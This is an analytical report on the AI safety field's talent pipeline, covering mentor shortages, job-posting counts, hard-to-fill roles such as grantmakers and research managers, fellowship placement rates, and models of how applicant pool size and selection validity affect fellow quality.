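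Research management may save mentors less time than one would expect. When MATS surveyed mentors after its winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research management, gained four productive hours, and valued the service at $3,000. If the four hours cover the whole programme, they are less than half the time a mentor would spend meeting one fellow for an hour a week. But the survey could have missed the larger benefit, because some of those mentors might not have taken on a fellow at all without a research manager.

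Programmes can also use less experienced mentors. SPAR lets junior graduate students and MATS fellows supervise projects close to their own research, so mentees can become mentors within months instead of years. Kidd recalls that even at MATS, he recruited Neel Nanda, now a prominent researcher at Google DeepMind, when Nanda had few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers Nanda one of the field's most impactful mentors. This is a single success that Kidd picked with hindsight, but it suggests that a strict bar for mentors will exclude some people who would have become good at it.

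Remote, part-time programmes save money and space, which helps SPAR take around three times as many people in a round as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR's participants have much less research impact on average, though he says there may be many confounders. MATS accepts remote fellows only case by case. Reading a draft takes a mentor just as long remotely, so a programme like SPAR still has to find more mentors, or mentors with lower expectations.

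Kidd would prefer to see more organisations founded, because each one creates jobs and eventually supervisors. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, he says, and MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Nanda objected that founding an AI safety organisation is very hard without experience in the field. He struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If he is right, new organisations compete for the same senior people at first and relieve the shortage only once their own staff can supervise.

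*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* also describes mentor availability as the biggest constraint on any programme. Its author, who has helped to launch and expand almost three mentored research programmes, thinks that as little as 20 to 30 minutes of a mentor's time each week could decide whether someone changes career. Many of the mentors had not thought of volunteering until somebody asked. This is one organiser's experience, without figures, but it fits the size of the field. If a quarter of Bakerlee's 160 people each supervised one newcomer at a time, there would be 40 places. MATS opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, which gives mentors access to its housing, offices and research managers, but the mentors still have to come from the same small field.

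## What jobs AI safety organisations advertise and which they cannot fill

AI safety organisations advertise few jobs for newcomers who have just finished a fellowship. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of them (6%) were open to early-career people, while about 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles. Employers also report that some of their more senior posts stay empty for lack of suitable candidates, so the field is short of senior people even though it has a surplus of junior applicants.

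### The June 2026 count

A role counted as open to early-career people if its title contained a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or its description asked for two years' experience or less. It counted as senior if its title contained "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "chief", "manager" or "founding", according to the project's *Method & limitations* (2026). A program applied these rules to adverts taken directly from each organisation's hiring system, so the result doesn't depend on someone's choice of which jobs to include.

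About half of the roles had titles like "Research Engineer", which don't indicate a level. Only 11 of the 69 adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The 6% includes only jobs clearly meant for juniors. A strong graduate could probably get some of the unmarked jobs, so the share open to juniors is likely higher. The senior share may be too high, because a "programme manager" can be a few years out of university.

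The sample is also small, and three organisations account for 51 of its 69 roles. *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 at Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models), 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research. GovAI and Redwood Research are missing because a program can't easily read their job pages. If one organisation had advertised two more internships that day, the early-career share would have been over 8%.

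The count covers only advertised posts, and organisations often fill senior posts through personal contacts. AIS Hiring Snapshot concludes that the true position is, if anything, worse for juniors. Unadvertised senior posts do lower juniors' share of all hiring, but they don't reduce the number of junior jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) used a larger sample, two years of AI roles on the organisation's job board, and found a somewhat different pattern. The board listed an average of 105 AI roles a month in 2024. Jobs for people with one to four or five to nine years' experience were the most common, and there were fewer entry-level and senior jobs. The two counts probably differ on senior jobs partly because they define "senior" differently, since a "research lead" with six years' experience is senior in one and mid-career in the other. Both counts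 include few jobs for people with no experience.

Several of the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) said that one to three years spent building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, can be enough to get hired. They made an exception for technical research, which is the work most fellowship applicants want to do.

### The roles employers struggle to fill

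*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published in May 2026, is the fullest public attempt to list the field's shortages. It draws on every relevant post and document its author could find from about the previous three years, plus five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. The author, who had been around AI safety for only four months, warns that most of the material comes from a few people who publish a lot. Most sections rely mainly on Ryan Kidd and MATS, and the one on grantmaking relies mainly on staff of Coefficient Giving. MATS raises money to train people and Coefficient Giving was recruiting, so both had reasons to publicise a shortage.

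The reported shortage of research managers is the clearest example of this dependence. The review and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) both describe them as particularly hard to find, but the latter also draws on a conversation with Kidd. The claim is still plausible, because a candidate needs to understand the research, manage people well and be willing to spend the day on other people's projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, now wants research managers too, according to its announcement of a $50 million fundraising round.

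There is some evidence from outside MATS on senior operations staff. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders, who put chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. An organisation without a good head of operations can't easily hire more researchers, because nobody has time to run the recruitment, contracts and budgets. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers and chiefs of staff who already know it. According to the review, most of the available candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission.

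Research training doesn't help much with this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by the same author, analysed three years of adverts from the 80,000 Hours board. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% had a management skills tag and 9% had a research tag. The tags record only the most important skills, so some posts without a research tag may also have needed a research background.

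The same data show strong demand for security specialists, who protect models and computer systems from theft and attack. Of the 645 posts at AI companies, 48.7% listed information security skills, more than listed software engineering or research. But 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could reduce the largest risks, so this isn't the share of all hiring at those companies. Frequent adverts also don't prove that the posts stay empty. The review's author relied partly on a 2023 survey for evidence that security specialists are scarce, and was unsure how demand would change now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit software flaws.

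The best evidence of unfilled posts concerns grantmakers, who decide which projects a funder pays for. The review estimates that 30 to 60 of them work in AI safety worldwide. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) recalls that he was the only candidate left when he got his offer, and that nobody else would have received one if he had refused. His team expected to give out over $140 million that year and had three people investigating grants. It wanted to hire three or four more but wasn't sure it could find them.

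Mendel thinks the main reason is that fewer people apply than one would expect. His team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them want to stay in research. Some strong researchers who do apply lack other qualities the job requires. He expected to lower the hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do long-term damage. He concedes that this may be the wrong trade-off.

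The following May, his employer, Coefficient Giving, was still short of people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by lukeprog, who works there, says that it routinely hires fewer people than planned and had just extended a deadline because too few had applied. One commenter asked why it didn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on people with some knowledge of the community for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars. lukeprog replied that such funders mostly choose among applications they receive, while Coefficient Giving's new hires would spend most of their time working out what is missing, designing a project and finding somebody to found it. The shortage is therefore partly due to how ambitious the job is.

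He also said that people straight out of university had done well in the generalist roles, and named four. But his team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers, a limit other employers also face with junior researchers.

Policy organisations want people who have worked in government. Teichman's interviews for MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn much of this only on the job. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also found it hard to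 hire Europeans who understand AI.

That survey suggests that one to three years of policy work is plenty of experience. But the evidence on policy hiring is thin. Teichman did few governance interviews, and the review's most comprehensive public source on the subject dates from 2023.

### How a post can draw hundreds of applicants and stay open

Many openings for generalists, meaning people who run operations, programmes or organisations, attract hundreds of applicants, according to anecdotes in the review, but almost none of them meet the employer's expectations. This can easily happen when a job has several requirements at once. Suppose 400 people apply to be chief of staff at a research organisation in Berkeley. One in ten has run operations at a growing organisation, one in ten knows AI safety well, and one in four could move there and accept the salary. If these qualities are independent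 of each other, the expected number who have all three is

400 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1

That one person may have another offer. The qualities also probably aren't independent, because people who know AI safety well tend to be young. The expected number is then below one, and the organisation may hire nobody that round.

Another 400 applicants from the same background would add less than one suitable person, whereas dropping the requirement to know the field would leave ten suitable people. Sources disagree about whether organisations could drop it. BlueDot reports that, because so few people have five years in AI safety, employers accept a strong record elsewhere if the candidate cares about the risks. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that even junior fieldbuilders, the people who run training programmes and recruit newcomers, need a deep knowledge of the field, and that there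 are almost no pools of experienced candidates outside it. When a commenter questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. Another commenter disagreed, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience with this work and networks of people who do it. If that is right, the problem is more about recruiting these people than about a shortage of them.

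Pay also limits whom these organisations can hire. BlueDot notes that most of the organisations it interviewed have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies.

More applications also take longer to read. SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many of the extra ones were weaker, although the number of good ones rose too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentions the work of sorting applications prepared with AI, and estimates that applicants might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. If 400 people each spend five hours, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and the organisation may still not hire anyone.

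Some applicants don't believe the employers. One commenter under lukeprog's post strongly doubted that these organisations get fewer than ten qualified people for each role, and accused them of rejecting good candidates over a vague lack of "fit". Outsiders can't easily check this, because employers rarely publish how many applicants met the stated requirements and why they rejected any of them.

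### What happens to fellows afterwards

Programmes report much better job outcomes than the shortage of junior posts would suggest. In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field.

MATS doesn't explain there how it arrived at 80%, but an earlier survey gave a similar result. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46%, had responded, and that 78% of those respondents, about 56 people, were working on alignment. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The 78% also includes people doing independent research, who may have had a grant or savings instead of a job.

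MATS's later survey, *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), is no more conclusive. It uses 123 responses from 2025 and warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap heavily or the figures must contain errors.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the best comparison with other programmes, and it also found that about 80% of alumni, in its case from nine fellowships, were still in AI safety. It identified alumni through LinkedIn, which misses people who left the field and never listed the fellowship. It had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and it calls its result directional. A third of the 647 profiles came from MATS. About 11% of all the alumni, and 20% of those from ERA, did another fellowship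 afterwards, so some people counted as "still in AI safety" may have been in a second training programme.

Anthropic's fellowship offers the most direct route into a job. A widely repeated figure is that over 40% of its first cohort joined the company. Anthropic planned that cohort for only 10 to 15 people, so 40% would be four to six of them. According to the current programme page, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety, and many others went to work on safety elsewhere.

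Other programmes can't easily copy the Anthropic fellowship as a route to a job. A fellow spends four months on a project that Anthropic staff proposed and supervise, so the company learns how that person works before deciding whether to hire. Anthropic also has far more jobs to offer than a think tank with 20 staff. An employer learns much less about someone from a remote, part-time programme, and its participants may never have intended to change career.

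The size of the 2026 fellowship cohorts is another reason for doubt. If the field has between 1,100 and 3,000 people and grows by 25% a year, as McAleese estimated, it adds 275 to 750 jobs. If 10% of staff also leave and organisations replace them, there are about 385 to 1,050 openings in total. The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Even if they took every opening, only 15% to 53% of them would get a job.

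Some of those fellows don't need a new job, because they are still students or already work in the field, and others will do a doctorate or independent research that would count as AI safety work in a survey. Hiring could also speed up. Coefficient Giving expects its AI and biosecurity teams to give out around $1 billion in 2026, and says in a job advert that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". But for this year's fellows to reach an 80% employment rate, the number of jobs would have to grow much faster than it did up to 2025, and many more jobs would have to be open to juniors.

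## Recruiting many applicants to find a few exceptional researchers

If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be, a programme should attract as many applicants as it can and pick the best. This would be a reason to recruit more widely even though MATS already rejects 94% of its applicants and the field has few junior jobs for the people it trains. Ryan Kidd makes a version of this argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He writes that most smart people are outside AI safety, and that grantmakers and selective programmes can turn down any weak applicants that outreach brings in.

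The argument holds only if talent is hard to spot before people apply but fairly easy to spot afterwards. If a programme couldn't tell good applicants from bad ones, it would be choosing at random, and doubling the number of applicants wouldn't improve the average person selected. So the value of a large pool depends on how much applicants differ in talent and how well a programme can pick the best.

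### How unequal research output is

Some careers have extremely unequal results. According to Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Todd's summary of the same review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), repeats a common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations over their careers than the other 90%. The top 10% would get 36% of all citations if that means five times as many per person, or 83% if it means five times as many in total. Todd thinks such differences are important and often underappreciated, but also "often oversold".

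Citations measure success after the fact, and some of that success is luck. A scientist may happen to choose a topic that becomes fashionable, and well-known papers attract further citations because they are well known. Researchers therefore differ less in what they could be expected to achieve than in what they did achieve. A highly cited paper on AI safety also may not reduce the risk from AI much.

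There is little direct evidence from AI safety. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives an average of 33 to 46 citations per fellow for the older cohorts. It doesn't show how those citations were distributed among fellows, so we can't tell whether a few fellows account for most of them.

### How well programmes can pick people

Selection validity is the correlation between how a selection process scores applicants and how well they later perform. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a process that predicts performance perfectly. If luck accounts for half the variance in performance, even a programme that measured ability perfectly would have a validity of only about 0.7, the square root of a half.

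*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average validities for ordinary jobs of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability. Unstructured interviews average 0.19 and years of experience 0.07. Combinations of up to five common methods average 0.47. But job-knowledge tests and work samples generally don't suit entry-level hiring, where people learn the skills after they start. Assuming a validity of 0.5 for a fellowship is therefore slightly generous.

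Research careers may be harder to predict. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,659 graduates of American programmes that train doctors to do research. Grades, admission-test scores and the length of the gap after college did not predict how much research people later did or whether they worked somewhere that suited their training. This was still true when the comparison included only the top and bottom fifths by grades or test scores. For 593 students at two universities, adding the admissions committee's overall score didn't help predict who would drop out.

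The most relevant data come from MATS, whose *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them during the programme. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026, or correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51.

These correlations are inflated because MATS fitted each model to between 55 and 67 fellows and then measured how well it explained the same fellows. MATS seems to have used about nine predictors for the later two cohorts, and nine random predictors would explain around 15% of the variation in samples of that size. The first cohort's model explained 8% of the variation with about five predictors, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

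Both this study and the doctors' study are also biased in the other direction, because they include only people who got in. Suppose a score has a validity of 0.5 among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 6% on that score alone. Among those admitted, the correlation between score and performance will be only about 0.2, because their scores hardly differ. A weak correlation among fellows is therefore compatible with a selection process that works quite well on the whole pool.

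The same problem complicates MATS's most striking result. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts). MATS takes this as significant evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight. But applicants who got in despite a weak score presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding ability. The result does suggest that the test is of little use for choosing among already strong candidates.

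It also isn't clear what MATS should try to predict. Reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and the mentors' ratings, and almost no correlation between the grades and later publications. A selection process could therefore be good at finding people who do well on one measure but useless for finding people who do well on another.

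MATS also risks rejecting good applicants by relying too much on its main application score. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes a cutoff around the 30th to 40th percentile of the people who reach the mentors, arguing that mentors almost never rank anyone below it. But mentors ranked about 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three tenths, and those 32 were a quarter of everyone they ranked in that sample. MATS may have had a special reason to let some of them through to the mentors, but a strict cutoff would still have excluded all 32.

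### What doubling the pool achieves

Suppose that applicants' ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that a programme has 126 places, the number MATS offered in summer 2026. If p is the share of applicants it admits and r is its selection validity, the average admitted fellow is

r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations above the average applicant. Here z is the score that a share p of applicants exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that score.

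With 2,200 applicants, p is 5.7%, z is 1.58 and φ(z)/p is 2.01. With 4,400, p is 2.9%, z is 1.90 and φ(z)/p is 2.29. Doubling the pool therefore raises the average fellow by 0.28 standard deviations if selection is perfect, 0.14 if validity is 0.5, and 0.08 if validity is 0.3.

Doubling this pool multiplies the benefit of selection by 1.14, whatever the validity. A programme with a validity of 0.50 could achieve the same gain by raising it to 0.57, which may be feasible. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that, among people who took a test of research judgement, the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main application score did, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. If two uncorrelated measures each have a validity of 0.3, the best combination of them has a validity of 0.42. This improves selection by 41%, compared with 14% from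 doubling the pool. MATS doesn't yet know whether the test also predicts how fellows perform.

A normal distribution may be the wrong model if some people produce many times the average output. In a lognormal distribution, each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies output by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. If that factor is 2.7, the top tenth of people produce 39% of the total, close to the lower reading of the claim about citations. The table shows the average fellow's output as a multiple of the average applicant's, both for this distribution and for a normal distribution in which one standard deviation equals 30% of average output.

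| | 2,200 applicants | 4,400 applicants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, perfect selection | 1.60 | 1.69 | 5% |
| Normal, validity 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 3% |
| Lognormal, perfect selection | 4.9 | 6.4 | 30% |
| Lognormal, validity 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 15% |

The gain is about five times as large with the heavier tail. A power law has an even heavier tail. If output follows a power law and the top tenth produce 46% of it, doubling the pool with perfect selection raises the average fellow's output by 59%.

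If we call the best one in a thousand applicants exceptional, a pool of 2,200 contains about 2.2 exceptional people. A programme with a validity of 0.5 would admit 1.2 of them and reject 1.0. Doubling the pool to 4,400 would raise the number admitted to 1.8 and the number rejected to 2.6. Doubling the places but keeping the original pool would raise the number admitted only to 1.6. This is a point in favour of large pools, even though the programme would turn away about three quarters of the extra exceptional applicants.

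All these figures assume that the new applicants are as good as the old ones. They may well be worse, since the people most suited to a programme are more likely to have heard of it already. Many of SPAR's extra applications were worse. If the second 2,200 applicants are half a standard deviation worse on average, the gain falls from 0.28 standard deviations to about 0.10, assuming perfect selection and a normal distribution.

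### What it costs

One applicant who recorded his hours spent 22 on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. Most people spend less, because MATS rejects them earlier. If his times are typical, applicants spent about 25,000 hours on the summer 2026 round. This estimate uses MATS's counts and assumes that everyone completed the form and the coding test, that the 804 people who reached the mentors wrote the mentor applications, and that the 519 whom mentors considered further did a work test. The total is around half the time that 120 fellows spend on ten weeks of full-time research.

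Another 2,200 applicants who got no further than the form and the coding test would spend about 13,000 hours applying. Under the lognormal model with a validity of 0.5, the 15% gain is worth roughly as much as 19 more fellows. MATS offers $43,200 per fellow for a stipend and computing in summer 2027, so those places would cost about $800,000, or $60 for every extra hour that applicants spend. Under the normal model, the gain is worth only four more fellows, or about $13 an hour. So a larger pool is plausibly worth applicants' time if output is very unequal, but probably isn't if output is close to normally distributed. This comparison slightly understates the value of a larger pool, because 19 more fellows would also need housing and mentors.

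Rejected applicants bear most of the burden of a process that benefits the programme. They can reuse some of their answers elsewhere, and a few may learn something from a work test, but a programme that asks for a long application has little reason to notice how much of other people's time and effort it uses.

MATS doesn't publish how much time its mentors spend on selection. If somebody spends 20 minutes reading each of the 804 applications and another hour on each of the 519, the total is nearly 800 hours, or eight for each of about 100 mentors. A mentor spends about as long in meetings with one fellow over ten weeks. Language models do the earlier grading, so MATS could double its pool without adding to the mentors' work if it raised the cutoff to send them the same number of people. The automatic score would then affect the outcome more, although it predicts mentors' choices only moderately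 well. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, MATS found that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a 68% chance of scoring higher than one they didn't rank, compared with 50% by chance.

Nobody seems to have measured how many rejected applicants give up on the field. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, so rejection doesn't put everyone off. It matters most if the people who give up are exceptional applicants whom a programme wrongly rejected. In the example above, the larger pool raises the number of exceptional people rejected by 1.6 and the number admitted by 0.6. If more than about a third of those extra rejected people would otherwise have entered the field on their own, but leave it because they were rejected, the field loses more exceptional researchers than it gains from the larger pool.

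### The dispute between Habryka and Kidd

Oliver Habryka thinks that a programme can't simply attract more people and keep its standards. In his reply to Kidd under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that the people it turns away will think they deserve resources from the field and will work against the filters, making every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, he says, capable groups try to damage the field's judgement to get in. He compares this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

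In terms of the calculation above, Habryka expects validity to fall as the pool grows. A fall from 0.50 to 0.44 would be enough to cancel the benefit of doubling the pool from 2,200 to 4,400 applicants, leaving the average fellow no better than before.

Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar in every programme for four years. He said he didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it, but that the pressure might come with time.

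Some applicants try to look better than they are. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. Such detectors make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. On the question with the most answers, mentors ranked 5.1% of flagged applicants and 9.7% of those whose text looked human. In the test of research judgement, people whom MATS caught cheating got high scores, but mentors didn't rank them. The process therefore stops some cheats, though nobody can count those it misses. These figures cover only one cohort, so they can't show whether gaming gets worse as the pool grows.

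Habryka also believes that MATS participants have already got worse. Kidd disagrees, and pointed to rising mentor ratings, a falling acceptance rate, and improving job placements and CodeSignal scores.

The acceptance rate gives little support to Kidd's argument. Habryka pointed out that his theory predicts a falling rate, because it means more people are trying to get past the filters. The rate can also fall because a larger share of applicants are weak.

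CodeSignal scores are poor evidence too, since they don't predict mentors' ratings. MATS found that in summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to its mission (both correlations were −0.33). In the previous cohort, both correlations were negative but weaker, and in the next, the correlation with knowledge was close to zero. Average test scores could therefore have risen while fellows' understanding of AI risk fell, in which case Kidd and Habryka would both be right because they meant different kinds of quality.

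Mentors' average ratings out of 10 have hardly changed, and MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows no steady rise in the share of high ratings either:

| Cohort | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote in late 2025, the latest cohort to finish had a slightly lower average rating than the cohort a year earlier. The next cohort did better, particularly in its share of high ratings, but different mentors rated it. Kidd may also have been thinking of earlier cohorts.

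The ratings also can't settle Habryka's complaint. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the scores. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments tends to give them higher scores on everything else. Kidd agreed with Habryka that mentors increasingly care about research execution, mostly in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug", because most mentors want fellows with those research skills.

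Habryka says he doesn't care much about extra machine-learning skill. He wants people who understand why AI might be an existential risk and care about preventing it. He accepts that people can often learn research taste on the job, but doubts that recruiting people who don't care about the risk will end well. Another commenter disagrees, and would rather have technical researchers who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, whether or not the risk motivates them.

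MATS does select for views about risk to some extent. On its summer 2026 form, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their order with a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors later ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that best matched the reference order, and 3.8% in the fifth that matched it worst. This is a rather weak answer to Habryka's criticism, because an applicant could learn the expected order from a few blog posts and the round took place after he made the criticism.

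Neither man's evidence is really about exceptional people, who could become more or less common whichever way the median moves. The closest evidence is a comment from somebody who attended both the fourth cohort and the eighth, in summer 2025. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly. He met fewer people in the later cohort who greatly impressed him, but the earlier one had also contained more who were "very incompetent". If he is right, selection has become better at excluding bad candidates without finding more outstanding ones, which would defeat the main purpose of a large pool. Another commenter suggested a simpler cause, that the first cohorts took people who had been interested in AI safety for years, leaving fewer of them for later cohorts.

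Some outstanding people may also look unimpressive on everything MATS measures. One mentor in the discussion recalled spending most of a 2017 internship sitting and thinking about AI safety, and producing only a few blog posts. He thinks this helped him think more deeply afterwards. He said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily judge, so for his latest group he had picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without producing such a project.

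## What a reported shortage can mean

Attracting more applicants helps a field only if recruitment can supply the people it lacks. METR and ALLFED could both truthfully say that they lack staff, but METR can't find suitable candidates for some very well-paid posts, while ALLFED needs money, having had to shrink when its main funder cut back. Trade bodies describe a third kind of shortage when they warn that the United States is training too few nuclear engineers.

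### Four kinds of shortage

The clearest case is a funded job that stays open, as with the grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving. Employers rarely publish figures on this, but an animal advocacy recruiter gave some in a reply to Ball (2025), *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*. They covered 3,000 jobs that her organisation had published between 2021 and 2024. Employers re-advertised 18% of the approximately 380 jobs that she classed as high-impact, and 2.5% of the rest. Her definition took scarce skills into account, which probably explains part of the difference. Employers didn't re-advertise the other 82% of high-impact jobs, though they may have given up on filling some of them.

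In other cases suitable people exist, but nobody pays them to do the work. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) gives vegan advocacy groups as an example. The head of a charity evaluator told 80,000 Hours that these groups had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but not enough money to hire them. Unfunded work like this produces no vacancies, so it would not appear in a count of job adverts.

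An employer may also need a skill that very few people have. In 2018, 80,000 Hours listed the kinds of people most needed for work on AI, including machine-learning researchers who could define a new field and also understood AI safety, and people who could run a non-profit of under 50 staff and knew the long-term issues around AI. But a post can also stay open because of low pay, a remote location, a slow security clearance or the employer's very high standards.

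Finally, a whole industry can have too few workers. People who claim this usually compare a forecast of jobs with the number of people in training or close to retirement. They may not have counted any current vacancies, and most of the jobs may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Two ways to test a vacancy

An economist would ask whether higher pay would fill the post. According to *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (May 2019), an organisation is talent-constrained only if it can't easily hire the people it needs at competitive pay. If it offers much less than candidates could earn elsewhere, it should expect to struggle to hire, and its real problem may be money.

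A funder would ask whether the organisation would prefer another good applicant or more money. This follows from 80,000 Hours' 2015 definition, under which a cause is short of a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. 80,000 Hours suggested asking leaders how they would trade one for the other. It had similarly asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

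These tests can give opposite results for the same vacancy. Suppose a research non-profit employs ten people at $100,000 each and wants to hire a research manager at the same salary. Everyone who could do the job earns $150,000 elsewhere, and nobody suitable applies. The director thinks a good manager would add work worth $400,000 a year, and that each extra dollar of donations would add about a dollar's worth of work.

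The organisation is short of people by the funder's test. A suitable applicant who accepted $100,000 would leave it $300,000 better off each year, so the director would rather have that applicant than any annual donation below $300,000. If she then advertises the job at $150,000 and three suitable people apply, there was no shortage by the economist's test, because a competitive salary fills the post.

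The director may still be right to leave it empty. If only the new manager gets $150,000, the organisation spends $150,000 on work worth $400,000 and should obviously hire. But if it has to raise everyone else to the same level, the hire costs

$150,000 + 10 × $50,000 = $650,000

which is more than the work is worth. A donor could cover the cost, but by the director's own valuation the money would do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with a smaller rise. If ten equally paid staff all get 10% more so that the organisation can attract an eleventh, the eleventh costs about twice the old salary. About a third of the leaders who answered a 2017 survey said that they worried about having to raise existing salaries in this way.

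A director can also report a shortage while turning down people who could do the job. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives an example in which each new employee uses up management time worth $100,000 a year. One applicant would produce $150,000 of value, another $110,000 and a third $100,000. After subtracting the management time, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best applicant is only 36% more productive than the second but five times as valuable. An employer who thinks this way will pay a great deal for the best applicant and would rather have almost any donation than the third. The result of the funder's test therefore depends on which applicant the question is about.

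Both tests have other weaknesses. The economist's test needs a figure for competitive pay, which is hard to choose for somebody who could earn $1 million at a company. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* expresses much less confidence that a non-profit should try to compete in that case. Higher pay also can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience in a field that hardly existed ten years ago. It can attract them from other employers, but if those employers also work on AI safety, the vacancy just moves to another organisation. METR's trouble hiring at up to $503,000 is therefore fairly good evidence of real scarcity, though it may partly reflect what AI companies pay for the same people.

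The funder's test depends on people's answers to a hypothetical question, and those answers caused much of the argument about shortages in effective altruism.

### The argument over "talent-constrained"

Effective altruism grew out of the question of where to give money. Many of its early members planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours called the movement's preoccupation with money one of its more serious mistakes, and argued that most of the causes it supported needed people more than money.

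AI safety was one of the examples. Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants and might not find enough good people to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added the $1 million it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. 80,000 Hours knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to pay safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. It doubted that higher salaries would help much, because few people were interested and the skills took years to learn. It also expected the imbalance to grow, because it estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years and knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly.

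This argument was reasonable for a small field with unspent grants. The article also warned that only people with the right skills could fill a particular gap. But many readers took away the simpler message that the movement needed talent, and talented people applied.

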